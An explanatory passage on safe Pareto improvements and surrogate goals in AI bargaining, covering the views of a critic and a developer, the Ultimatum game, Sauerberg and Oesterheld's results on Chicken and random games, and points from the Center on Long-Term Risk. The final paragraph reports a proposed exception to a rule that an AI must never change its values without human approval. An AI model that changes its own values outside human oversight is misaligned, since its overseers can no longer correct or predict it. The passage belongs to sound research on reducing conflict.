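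The parliaments have to assume that the commissions will treat equivalent games alike, though they don't have to estimate the risk of war or agree on a fair division of the desert. One online critic doubts that this assumption is realistic once everyone knows that conflict has become less harmful. People may start to ignore threats they used to take seriously, or make threats they wouldn't have dared to make before. The critic still expects the approach to work in some settings, but not to prevent most threats from being carried out.

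One of the idea's developers replied that delegation can help. Suppose two parties hire lawyers to negotiate for them and pay the lawyers as if the harmless clash were a real one. The lawyers then have as much reason to be careful as before, even if their clients beg them never to give in. The developer conceded that clients might choose more aggressive lawyers. For a similar reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an AI may need to adopt a surrogate goal before it decides what to demand. If it sets its demands first, it has no stake in the surrogate threats it will face later, and so has less reason to moderate its demands.

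Sometimes one party can make a safe Pareto improvement alone, as Bob does with his surrogate goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer still require it to leave the other party no worse off, because people often retaliate when they feel cheated. They cite the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A purely self-interested second player would accept almost any offer, but in experiments people often end up with an equal split.

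Making conflict less bad for both sides doesn't necessarily end the harm. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) analyse a version of Chicken in which a crash is worth −9 to each driver. Their arrangement raises this to −2 each, for example by having both drivers swerve in seven of every twelve cases where they would have crashed, and still crash in the other five. In a slightly different version, the best arrangement of the kind they study, even with payments between the drivers, raises one driver's payoff from a crash to −6 and leaves the other's at −9.

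Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. They found safe Pareto improvements more often, and larger ones, when the players could pay each other or commit to destroying some of their own winnings. Every payoff in these games was a random number between 0 and 1, so the results are weak evidence about disputes in which one outcome is vastly worse than all the others.

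An arrangement can also leave everyone better off than they would otherwise have been and still not be every party's first choice. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Oesterheld with pointing out this gap in the case for safe Pareto improvements. For example, Bob might do better with a surrogate goal than without one, but better still with an AI that refused all threats, if coercers didn't punish him for it.

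Developers might also accidentally prevent an AI from using surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a safety rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the rule would stop the surviving AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.
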